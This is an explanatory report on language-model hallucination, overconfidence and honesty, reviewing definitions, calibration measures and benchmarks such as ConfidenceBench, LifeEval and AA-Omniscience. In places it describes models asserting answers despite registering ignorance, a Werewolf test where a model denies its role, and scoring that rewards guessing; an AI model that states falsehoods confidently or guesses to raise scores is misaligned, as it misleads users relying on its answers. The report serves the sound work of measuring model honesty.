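# Why language models state wrong answers with confidence and fail to say what they know, and how both are measured

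## What it means for a model to know something and to say it honestly

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often state false things as confidently as true ones. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports how three models answered the question "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't match the initials, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek's chatbot answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no model said "I don't know" or asked for context. In genomics, PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software that represents the variation between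 many genomes in a single graph (*Building pangenome graphs*, 2024).

Models also sometimes fail to give a correct answer that they have stored. Researchers treat both failures as problems of honesty. Knowing how a model arrives at an answer helps explain what they mean by that term.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large collection of writing. Kalai and colleagues compare the resulting model to autocomplete. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it may well supply a date even if that date appeared nowhere in its training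 text. Post-training then uses example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards to turn the model into an assistant. This changes which continuations are likely, so that questions tend to get helpful replies, but the chatbot still writes one token at a time.

At each step the program picks a token, appends it to the text and computes the probabilities again. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. With sampling, the same question can get different answers on different runs, so a single answer is weak evidence about what the model has stored.

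The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Suppose someone asks a model where the Empire State Building is, and it gives "NYC" a probability of 0.45 (the numbers here are invented). It gives "New" 0.50, then "York" 0.98, then "City" 0.90, so "New York City" gets about 0.44. Each answer gets less than one half, although the model has put nearly 0.9 of its probability on the right place. More generally, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) explain in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probabilities measure uncertainty about how to word a claim, so a claim with many wordings may have a low probability in each. Long answers also score lower than short ones because more token probabilities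 are multiplied together, and researchers often correct for length.

"The model's confidence" can mean at least three things. It can mean a token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to a token. It can also mean a stated confidence, which is a number or word the model writes about its own answer. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to state its confidence in arithmetic answers. After answering 897 to 952 − 55, for example, it would add "61%" or "Medium". Finally, confidence can mean tone, such as the difference between "PGGB stands for" and "my guess would be".

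These three can disagree. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024), a critique of current post-training, points out that a model could be "certain", in the sense of token probability, that its reply should include the words "I'm not sure". It could also be undecided between several replies that are all worded very confidently. The PGGB answers may well be an example of the second case, where another run would have given a different answer, also in confident language.

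In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) use a measure intermediate between token probability and stated confidence. They show a model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability the model gives to the token "True". This is still a token probability, but it concerns the claim itself and does not depend on how many ways the claim can be phrased.

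### Honesty as self-knowledge plus self-expression

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful definition for organising these ideas. It calls a model honest if it has two abilities. Self-knowledge is the ability to recognise what it knows and what it doesn't, which lets it admit ignorance or express a suitable degree of confidence. Self-expression is the ability to put its knowledge faithfully into its answers, whether that knowledge came from training or from the text the user supplied.

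Li and colleagues distilled this from several older definitions, which ask for rather different things:

- Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, want accurate information, calibration (being right 80% of the time when claiming 80% confidence) and candour about the model's own knowledge and, where possible, its internal state. Imitating the manner of a humble expert does not suffice.
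- *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system honest if it avoids asserting anything it does not believe.
- Lin and colleagues ask that a model be able to communicate everything it represents internally.
- Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" as an umbrella for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness.
- Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, take their rule from the Analects of Confucius: answer what you know and admit what you do not.
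- Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BEHONEST*, a set of honesty tests, add that a model should not deceive and should not change its answer for irrelevant reasons.

These definitions can give different verdicts on the same system. *Truthful AI* requires that if a system states S, then it believes S. A system that states nothing meets this condition, as the paper points out, but it would fail Lin and colleagues' test and the self-expression half of the survey's definition. A model that actually believed in Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth would be honest and deluded in the vocabulary of *Truthful AI*. Under the survey's definition, it would fail on self-knowledge, and reaching that verdict doesn't require settling what the model believes.

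Yang and colleagues define honesty with a formula. Let k be 1 if the model knows the answer to a question and −1 if it does not. Let c be 1 for a correct reply, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". The reply counts as honest when k × c = 1, which means the model either knows the answer and gives it correctly, or does not know and admits it. A wrong reply never counts as honest, because the product is always 0. A lucky guess on an unknown question doesn't count either, because it gives −1, even though the user gets the right answer. The value of k has to be determined separately.

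### What counts as knowing

The most common way to set k is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. Yang and colleagues sample several answers, such as ten, and count the question as known if the share of correct answers reaches a chosen threshold. Chern and colleagues also use repeated sampling. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) adds a middle grade of "weak" knowledge. On its collection of obscure facts, one sampled answer was enough to flag unknown facts with a precision of 0.91 to 0.97, but distinguishing known facts from weakly known ones took at least four samples.

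Sampling measures performance, and Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, object that it confuses inconsistency with ignorance. They instead define knowledge as exposure to the answer in training. Using Pythia, a model whose training text is public, they searched that text for documents that answer each of about 51,000 trivia questions, and called a question answerable if they found one. Under a stricter sampling rule, a question counts as unanswerable unless the model gets it right every time. Of the questions that failed this rule, 94.7% were answerable by the exposure standard. But so were 10,672 of the 11,266 questions in their test set, the same 94.7%, so the figure may mostly reflect how much trivia a huge text collection contains rather than a fault in the sampling rule. Exposure is also a generous standard, since a model does not retain everything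 it was trained on.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates two notions that the other definitions combine. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one setting that closely resembles the original source, such as the Wikipedia passage cut off just before the key name. It *knows* the fact only if it correctly answers all four questions about it, two phrasings in each direction. An answer counts as correct if more than half of the gradable replies among eight samples are right. A fact that is encoded but not known is one the model has stored but does not reliably produce.

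A fourth approach measures knowledge by how the model scores several candidate answers, rather than by the one it chooses. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) lists plausible answers to a question, pairs each correct one with each incorrect one, and defines knowledge as the share of pairs in which the model scores the correct answer higher. For the capital of France, two correct answers ("Paris" and "the city of Paris") and three wrong ones (London, Lyon and New York) make six pairs. A model that ranks "the city of Paris" below Lyon but gets the other pairs right has a knowledge score of 5/6. The candidate scores may come from token probabilities or from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and the two can give different results.

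None of these definitions is the true one, and a result about what models "know" means little unless the reader knows which one the researchers used. Calderon and colleagues' distinction seems the most helpful for understanding everyday failures, because it allows that a model can have a fact but fail to produce it when asked in the wrong way.

### Five cases

A model may or may not know the answer to a question, and it may or may not give an answer, which makes four cases. In a fifth case, the model contradicts something it holds to be true.

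| Case | Example | Under the survey's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Knows and says | Asked for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris". | Honest |
| Does not know and says so | Asked whether nuclear war will break out in 2050, the model replies that it cannot predict this and does not know. | Honest |
| Does not know and asserts | Asked what PGGB stands for, the model answers "Perfect Guard Group Buy". | Self-knowledge fails |
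| Knows and fails to say | The model can say where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club), but cannot say which famous band played its first gig there. | Self-expression fails |
| Asserts what it holds to be false | In the party game Werewolf, a model assigned the role of werewolf tells the other players that it is not one. | Self-expression fails, though the definition does not single this case out |

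*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, distinguishes what nobody knows from what a particular model doesn't know. The nuclear war example is the easier case because a model can learn to answer "I don't know" to questions about the distant future without learning anything about itself. The question about PGGB has an answer, so the model would have to recognize that it doesn't know that answer.

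Even PGGB's place in the third row is an assumption. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) points out that a wrong answer does not by itself show whether the model lacked the knowledge or said something at odds with it. A preprint on the PanGenome Graph Builder was online by October 2024, over a year before anyone asked the three chatbots the question, so one or more of them may have had the name stored. A simple check would be to ask again with the word "genomics" in the question. If a chatbot then gave the right name, the example would belong in the fourth row, with Oasis.

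A model may also register internally that it doesn't know something and assert an answer anyway. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) studied models that no longer reliably admitted ignorance after further training on specialised tasks. It concluded that they could still tell what they knew from what they didn't but had stopped expressing the difference, and it recovered much of their honesty by restoring selected neurons to their earlier values. The category "does not know and asserts" therefore covers two faults, failing to recognise a gap in knowledge and failing to admit one.

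In the Werewolf case from Chern and colleagues, the experimenters state the truth in the instructions, so they do not have to guess what the model believes. But the game requires concealment, so a false denial shows that the model will play a role without showing that it would mislead a user who wanted a straight answer.

### Error, hallucination, overconfidence and lying

An answer is an error if it doesn't match the world, whatever the model knows and whatever its tone. A hallucination is a plausible error presented as fact. A hedged wrong answer, such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps Perfect Guard Group Buy?", is still an error but hardly a hallucination in this sense.

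Overconfidence is a property of many answers taken together. A model that attaches 60% confidence to each of a hundred answers and gets sixty right is not overconfident, despite its forty errors. It would be overconfident if it had claimed 90% each time. A model can also be underconfident. Lin and colleagues give the example of GPT-3 correctly finding that 23 divided by 4 has a remainder of 3, but rating its confidence only "Medium". *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) concludes that accuracy and honesty can differ, since a model may be frequently right while claiming more than it has grounds for, or occasionally wrong while claiming no more than it should.

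Human lying usually means intentionally saying something false that one does not believe. In 2021, *Truthful AI* doubted that anyone could say what beliefs, if any, systems like GPT-3 had, and proposed a substitute definition for machines: a false statement strongly selected for because it benefits the speaker, with little or no selection for truth. The PGGB replies do not obviously meet either definition. Nothing suggests that the chatbots had identified the correct expansion and chose another, and it is hard to see how "Perfect Guard Group Buy" would benefit anyone.

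When researchers call such replies dishonest, they usually mean that what the model says does not match what it knows. This report uses the word in the same sense, without assuming intent. Not everyone accepts this usage. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* argues that reporting one's uncertainty requires introspection, and that language models by themselves lack it. On this view, even a well-placed "I'm not sure" reflects the kind of text that usually surrounds a fact and is not an honest report of the model's confidence.

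## How stated confidence compares with accuracy

Researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with the share of its answers that are right, whether or not that confidence reflects anything inside the model. This requires only the model's replies, so it also works for commercial systems that hide their token probabilities.

### Asking for a number

Researchers usually measure stated confidence by asking the model for it along with the answer. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask for the letter of a multiple-choice answer and a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt for their test, ConfidenceBench, explains that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ask for brief reasoning, an answer to the multiple-choice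 question, and a probability for every option, adding up to 1. Other researchers ask for confidence in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a scale from "very low" to "very high" with a percentage and with the true-or-false method of Kadavath and colleagues.

The way a model is asked for its confidence affects how confident it says it is. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that asking for confidence separately from the answer reduced overconfidence on hard tasks, and that giving a model a human persona usually made it underconfident. According to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), such differences in method are one reason studies disagree about whether models can recognise the limits of their knowledge.

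Stated confidence also tends to be coarse. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025), older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 consistently stated more than 80% confidence, in multiples of five, whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities were also high, but they varied more and were above 80% more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated than token probability in the three models that allowed the comparison. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because stated confidence can about match accuracy on average without being higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Michael and colleagues also had the models reason before answering in all but one of their question sets, and once the reasoning has named an answer, the token probability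 of that answer is bound to be high.

### Three measures and what each one misses

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in six of its answers, and three of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other four, and three of those are right too. Its average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 18 percentage points.

*Expected calibration error* looks at each level of confidence separately. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring its sign, and then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

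ECE = 6/10 × |0.50 − 0.90| + 4/10 × |0.75 − 0.60| = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The score here is larger than the overall figure of 18 points because, in that figure, the model's underconfidence at 60% cancels some of its overconfidence at 90%.

Li and colleagues point out that the result depends on the width of the bins. With only two bins, below and above 50%, all ten answers would fall into the upper one and the error would drop to 0.18. A more serious weakness is that a model could state 60% for all ten answers and get a perfect score of 0, although its confidence would not help a user find the four wrong ones.

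The *Brier score* needs no bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance between that result and the stated confidence:

Brier = [3 × (0.9 − 1)² + 3 × (0.9 − 0)² + 3 × (0.6 − 1)² + 1 × (0.6 − 0)²] / 10 = 0.33

Lower scores are better. The three wrong answers at 90% contribute nearly three quarters of the total, because squaring gives confident errors much more weight. A model gets its best expected score by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is q and the model states p, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

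The second term in that formula, q(1 − q), depends only on how likely the model is to be right, not on the confidence it states, so two perfectly calibrated models can have different Brier scores. A model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence scores 0.25, while one that is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence scores about 0.05.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 3 of them, the same confidence in 12 and the lower confidence in 9:

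AUROC = (3 + 12/2) / 24 = 0.375

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, so this model does worse than chance. A user who trusted the answers given with 90% confidence and checked those given with 60% would be checking the more accurate group.

The overall level of a model's confidence does not affect its AUROC. A model that stated 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would score a perfect 1. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash play a game of guessing what 20 quick sketches depicted. It averaged fewer than one correct guess per game and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14. Its AUROC was still 0.74, because its few correct guesses tended to carry higher confidence than its wrong ones.

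### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, on questions from six sets. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But the gap varied widely between sets, and on some, accuracy exceeded confidence. GPT-4o stated 86% confidence on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test and got 36% right. On reading questions from a US college admission test, OpenAI's o3 stated 76% confidence and got 98% right.

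These sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers also built LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. A typical question asks at what age an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth. The researchers varied the person's sex, the minimum age and the margin, which was 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They used official US life tables to calculate the true probability that a guess would fall within the margin. For each age in that range, they multiplied the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, then added up the results. Every stated confidence therefore has a correct value to compare it with, which is rare in this field.

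With a margin of one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average when the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* had already found the effect in language models, and found that their confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did.

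The makers of five of the 11 models call them reasoning models, meaning that they work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval, these models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. Their confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probability, at 0.94 compared with 0.48. They gave finer estimates too, stating a multiple of five 61% of the time, compared with 91% for the chat models.

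The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence grew as questions got harder. On their scale, 0 means a model's confidence fell as much as its accuracy, and a value near 1 means its confidence barely changed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.05. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, scored 0.996, so it must have stated confidence near its average of 80% on both easy and hard questions.

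Memorization could explain some of this, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the responses for signs that they drew on specific table values. It found strong signs in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in fewer than 1% of responses from two Claude Sonnet models, which were also fairly well calibrated, with errors of 0.040 and 0.063.

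The study's labels of "reasoning" and "chat" may also not reflect how much each model reasoned during the test. The two Sonnets are labeled reasoning models but solved fewer than half of the logic puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash is labeled a chat model but solved 97%, about as many as the other three reasoning models.

### Is the hard-easy effect a statistical artefact?

Psychologists have argued about the same effect in people for decades. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, describe three ways in which it can arise without any bias in judgement:

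- Confidence has a floor and a ceiling. If someone gets 97% of a test right, their confidence can exceed their accuracy by three points at most, but it can fall short by far more. Random slips in reporting therefore look like underconfidence on easy tests, and the reverse happens on hard ones.
- Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so luck counts twice. An unlucky run of questions lowers a person's measured accuracy and raises their measured overconfidence by the same amount.
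- Confidence and accuracy correlate imperfectly. When a test is unusually hard, confidence will tend to lie closer to its average than accuracy does.

When Juslin and colleagues controlled for the first two in human answers to general knowledge questions, the effect nearly disappeared.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, took the argument further with a proof. Across a set of tests, the effect appears whenever

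(spread of average confidence) × (correlation of confidence with accuracy) < (spread of accuracy)

where spread means standard deviation. Someone who states random numbers meets this condition, because the correlation is zero. So, in almost every realistic case, does a judge who is perfectly calibrated on each question, because luck makes test results vary more than the judge's confidence. Merkle concludes that finding the effect tells us nothing about how a judge arrives at a confidence.

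LifeEval avoids most of these problems. Its accuracy comes from life tables, so luck doesn't affect it, and the researchers set the difficulty instead of inferring it from the scores. A perfectly calibrated model would show no gap at any margin. The floor at zero still matters, because 9.6% is close to it and stated confidence can err further upward than downward, but the effect looks small. The largest estimate Merkle cites for the random error in people's reported confidence is a variance of 0.03. By a rough calculation, adding that much noise to 9.6% and cutting off negative values would raise the average to about 13%, far below the 34.2% that the models stated.

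So most of the gap between confidence and accuracy on LifeEval seems to be real. Models lower their confidence as questions get harder, but not by enough. Comparisons between ready-made tests are less trustworthy, at least where the gaps are small, but GPT-4o's 50-point gap on the logic puzzles is too large to be due to chance.

### Missing information and past performance

Doctors may have to decide without all the facts. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested how five models respond in this situation, using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

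The researchers first added warnings to the questions. The strongest was that the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-5's average confidence went from 81% to 80%, GPT-4o's from 91% to 90% and GPT-4o-mini's from 90% to 86%. The researchers take this as a failure by the models to heed uncertainty. That seems too harsh, because the questions had not changed and accuracy hardly moved, so a well-calibrated model would have had no reason to lower its confidence.

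In their second experiment, which is more informative, they replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". In the last column, a confident error is a wrong choice with a stated confidence of at least about 80%.

| Model | Right, original questions | Stated confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" after removal | Stated confidence after removal | Confident errors after removal |
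|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

(The published figures for the fifth model, Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, contradict each other, with more confident errors than errors.)

GPT-5 chose a wrong answer more often than the other three models, but it made far fewer confident errors because its confidence fell by 12 points. How often it declined to answer, the kind of score covered in the next section, does not show this. The replacement option is also a little unfair, because a model that had worked out the correct treatment but could not find it in the list had enough information, and the accurate reply would have been "none of the above".

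People also adjust their confidence after seeing how a task went. Cash and colleagues tested whether models do too. In the sketch game, players guessed what 20 drawings showed, predicting their score beforehand and estimating it afterwards without being told which guesses were right. The researchers ran each model 30 times.

| Player | Predicted score | Estimate afterwards | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
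| 164 people | 13.10 | 12.87 | 12.38 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 12.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 14.40 | 0.93 |

After the game, people's confidence became slightly more accurate, while both models became more confident, including the one that had failed at nearly everything. The researchers suggest that people notice how hard a task feels as they do it, and that models have no such feeling to go on.

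Two later studies in the same paper had more mixed results. In one, people and models estimated their scores on 22 trivia questions with two options each. People lowered their estimates from 11.15 to 9.69, which was further below their actual score of 11.52 and below the 11 expected from guessing. Gemini again raised its estimate, from 14.76 to 16.47, after getting only 9.82 right. Claude 3.5 Haiku lowered its estimate from 14.76 to 13.69, closer to its score of 13.16. It also lowered its estimate and came closer to its score in the other study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been underconfident on the trivia questions and correctly raised its estimate.

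People were also no better than the models at telling which of their own trivia answers were right. Their AUROC was 0.50, which is chance, compared with 0.65 for Sonnet and 0.57 for ChatGPT-4o. Across all five studies, which also covered American football games and the Oscars, Cash and colleagues judged the models' confidence to be about as accurate as people's, and perhaps slightly more accurate.

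### Confidence as a habit of the model

A chatbot's stated confidence of 88% may be more informative about the chatbot than about its answer. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", written by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each text to its author and state their confidence. Lee repeated the task, with variations, over 1,081 sessions.

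In the plainest version, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 stated almost the same confidence, 87% and 88%, but Gemini was right 76% of the time and DeepSeek 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Across the versions that used matching, average confidence ranged from 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88% for Gemini and DeepSeek. Within each model, the correlation between confidence and being right was weak, ranging from −0.27 for GPT-4o to +0.12 for Claude Fable 5. It was negative for three models, which were more confident when they were wrong, and indistinguishable from zero for two.

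In the plainest version, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 64%, and 63% of its answers were right, so it had almost no overconfidence overall. But the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was −0.015, so its confidence did not help identify which answers were wrong.

Lee used only three texts, chosen because they defy expectations. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. A judge who relied on cues that usually work would be confident and wrong here, so the negative correlations may partly reflect the choice of texts. Juslin and colleagues describe a similar dispute over studies of people, in which some psychologists argued that unrepresentative questions had caused much of the overconfidence.

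The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because every model was given the same texts. They also appear in a much larger test, in which Michael and colleagues showed models nearly 1,800 answers, told them that these were their own earlier answers, and asked how likely each was to be right. Of these answers, 52% were right. The average estimate was 54% for o3 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.

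### Are newer models better calibrated?

ConfidenceBench gives the most direct comparison, because it covers several generations of models from the same companies. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private four-option questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions are about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. A quarter are calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest ask about things that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The table gives some of the results.

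| Model | Right | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
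| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |

The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question. Their Brier score was practically the same as those of the two best models, since the difference was smaller than the variation in the models' scores from run to run. One person is too few to show how people in general would do.

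Five of the 15 models had a Brier score worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. This comparison is harsher than it looks, because the q(1 − q) term favors a player who is usually wrong and states a suitably low confidence. A model that got 67% right and always stated 67% would be perfectly calibrated but still score 0.22. Claude Opus 4.1 scored better than that, so its confidence carried some information even though its score was worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, whereas it would have scored about 0.25 by stating 55% every time. Nearly all of its stated confidences were either close to 25% or above 80%.

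On the unknowable questions, the stronger models mostly stated 25%, so their stated confidence reflected that they were guessing. They were right more often than that, which makes them slightly underconfident.

Within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet lines, each release had a better (lower) Brier score than the one before. The gain from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 came from more right answers, since calibration error got slightly worse. Opus 4.6 improved on both Brier score and calibration error. Google's results are mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro halved the Brier score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Flash-Lite, from the same new generation, had the worst score of all 15 models. Size also seems to matter, since the larger model did better within each generation. More reasoning seems to help up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard and 0.121 with high.

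In other studies, the confidence of OpenAI's newer models was also closer to their accuracy. On the original medical questions, GPT-4o was overconfident by 12.5 points and GPT-5 underconfident by 2. On Lee's matching task, GPT-4o was overconfident by 60 points and GPT-5.6 Sol by 1. Lee thinks this improvement could be the result of deliberate training. But DeepSeek V4, a 2026 model, was overconfident by 65 points on the same task, and Cash and colleagues saw no improvement over the year and a half to March 2025. None of these studies tested a model released after July 2026.

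The newer large models from OpenAI and Anthropic appear better calibrated than their predecessors, though a newer model is not necessarily better. A model that is well calibrated on one kind of question may also be poorly calibrated on another. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident on medical questions in their original form, but overconfident by 50 points after Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct answers.

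## Tests that let a model say "I don't know"

A model can give an answer with a stated confidence, such as 60%, or it can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Many tests of knowledge cannot measure abstention because they report only the percentage of questions a model got right. On these tests, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

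### Three outcomes

A test that gives credit for admitting ignorance needs at least three outcomes: right, wrong and abstained. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, sorts replies this way. They also suggested a way to combine the outcomes into one score, which *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adopted. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer incurs a penalty. *AA-Omniscience* sets the penalty at one point, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

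In BeHonest, Chern and colleagues first used repeated sampling to identify which answers a model knew, then checked whether it answered those questions and declined the rest. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience don't test what the model knows first, so they score a wrong answer the same whether the model lacked the fact or had stored it and failed to produce it.

AA-Omniscience has the fullest results for current models. Jackson and colleagues built it at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems. An automated agent wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities, and rewrote or removed ambiguous ones. The researchers tried each question on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a chatbot is wrong on everyday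 questions.

The models have no web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the replies into four classes instead of three. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough. If the model replies that it isn't certain of the value without checking a table, the reply counts as not attempted.

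### From replies to scores

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the percentages of questions that a model gets right, gets partially right, gets wrong and does not attempt. They add up to 100. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

accuracy = *c*

net score = *c* − *i*

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*) = *i* / (100 − *c*)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. It estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

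Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly. It abstained or gave partial answers on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere between 51% and 63%.

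Fable 5.2 gave about 91 full answers per 100 questions, and 12 of these, or 13%, were wrong, so its rate of 57% does not mean that most of what it says is false. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news item, wrongly describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which add up to 142%. Under that definition, the total could not exceed 100%.

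The next table adds three models from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The figures for wrong answers and for Opus 5.5's accuracy were calculated from the published scores with the formulas above. The last column gives wrong answers as a share of all full answers, right or wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate | Share of full answers that are wrong |
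|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 to the same questions, but it has a higher hallucination rate. It answers more questions correctly, which leaves fewer that it could get wrong, but it gives wrong answers to a larger share of those.

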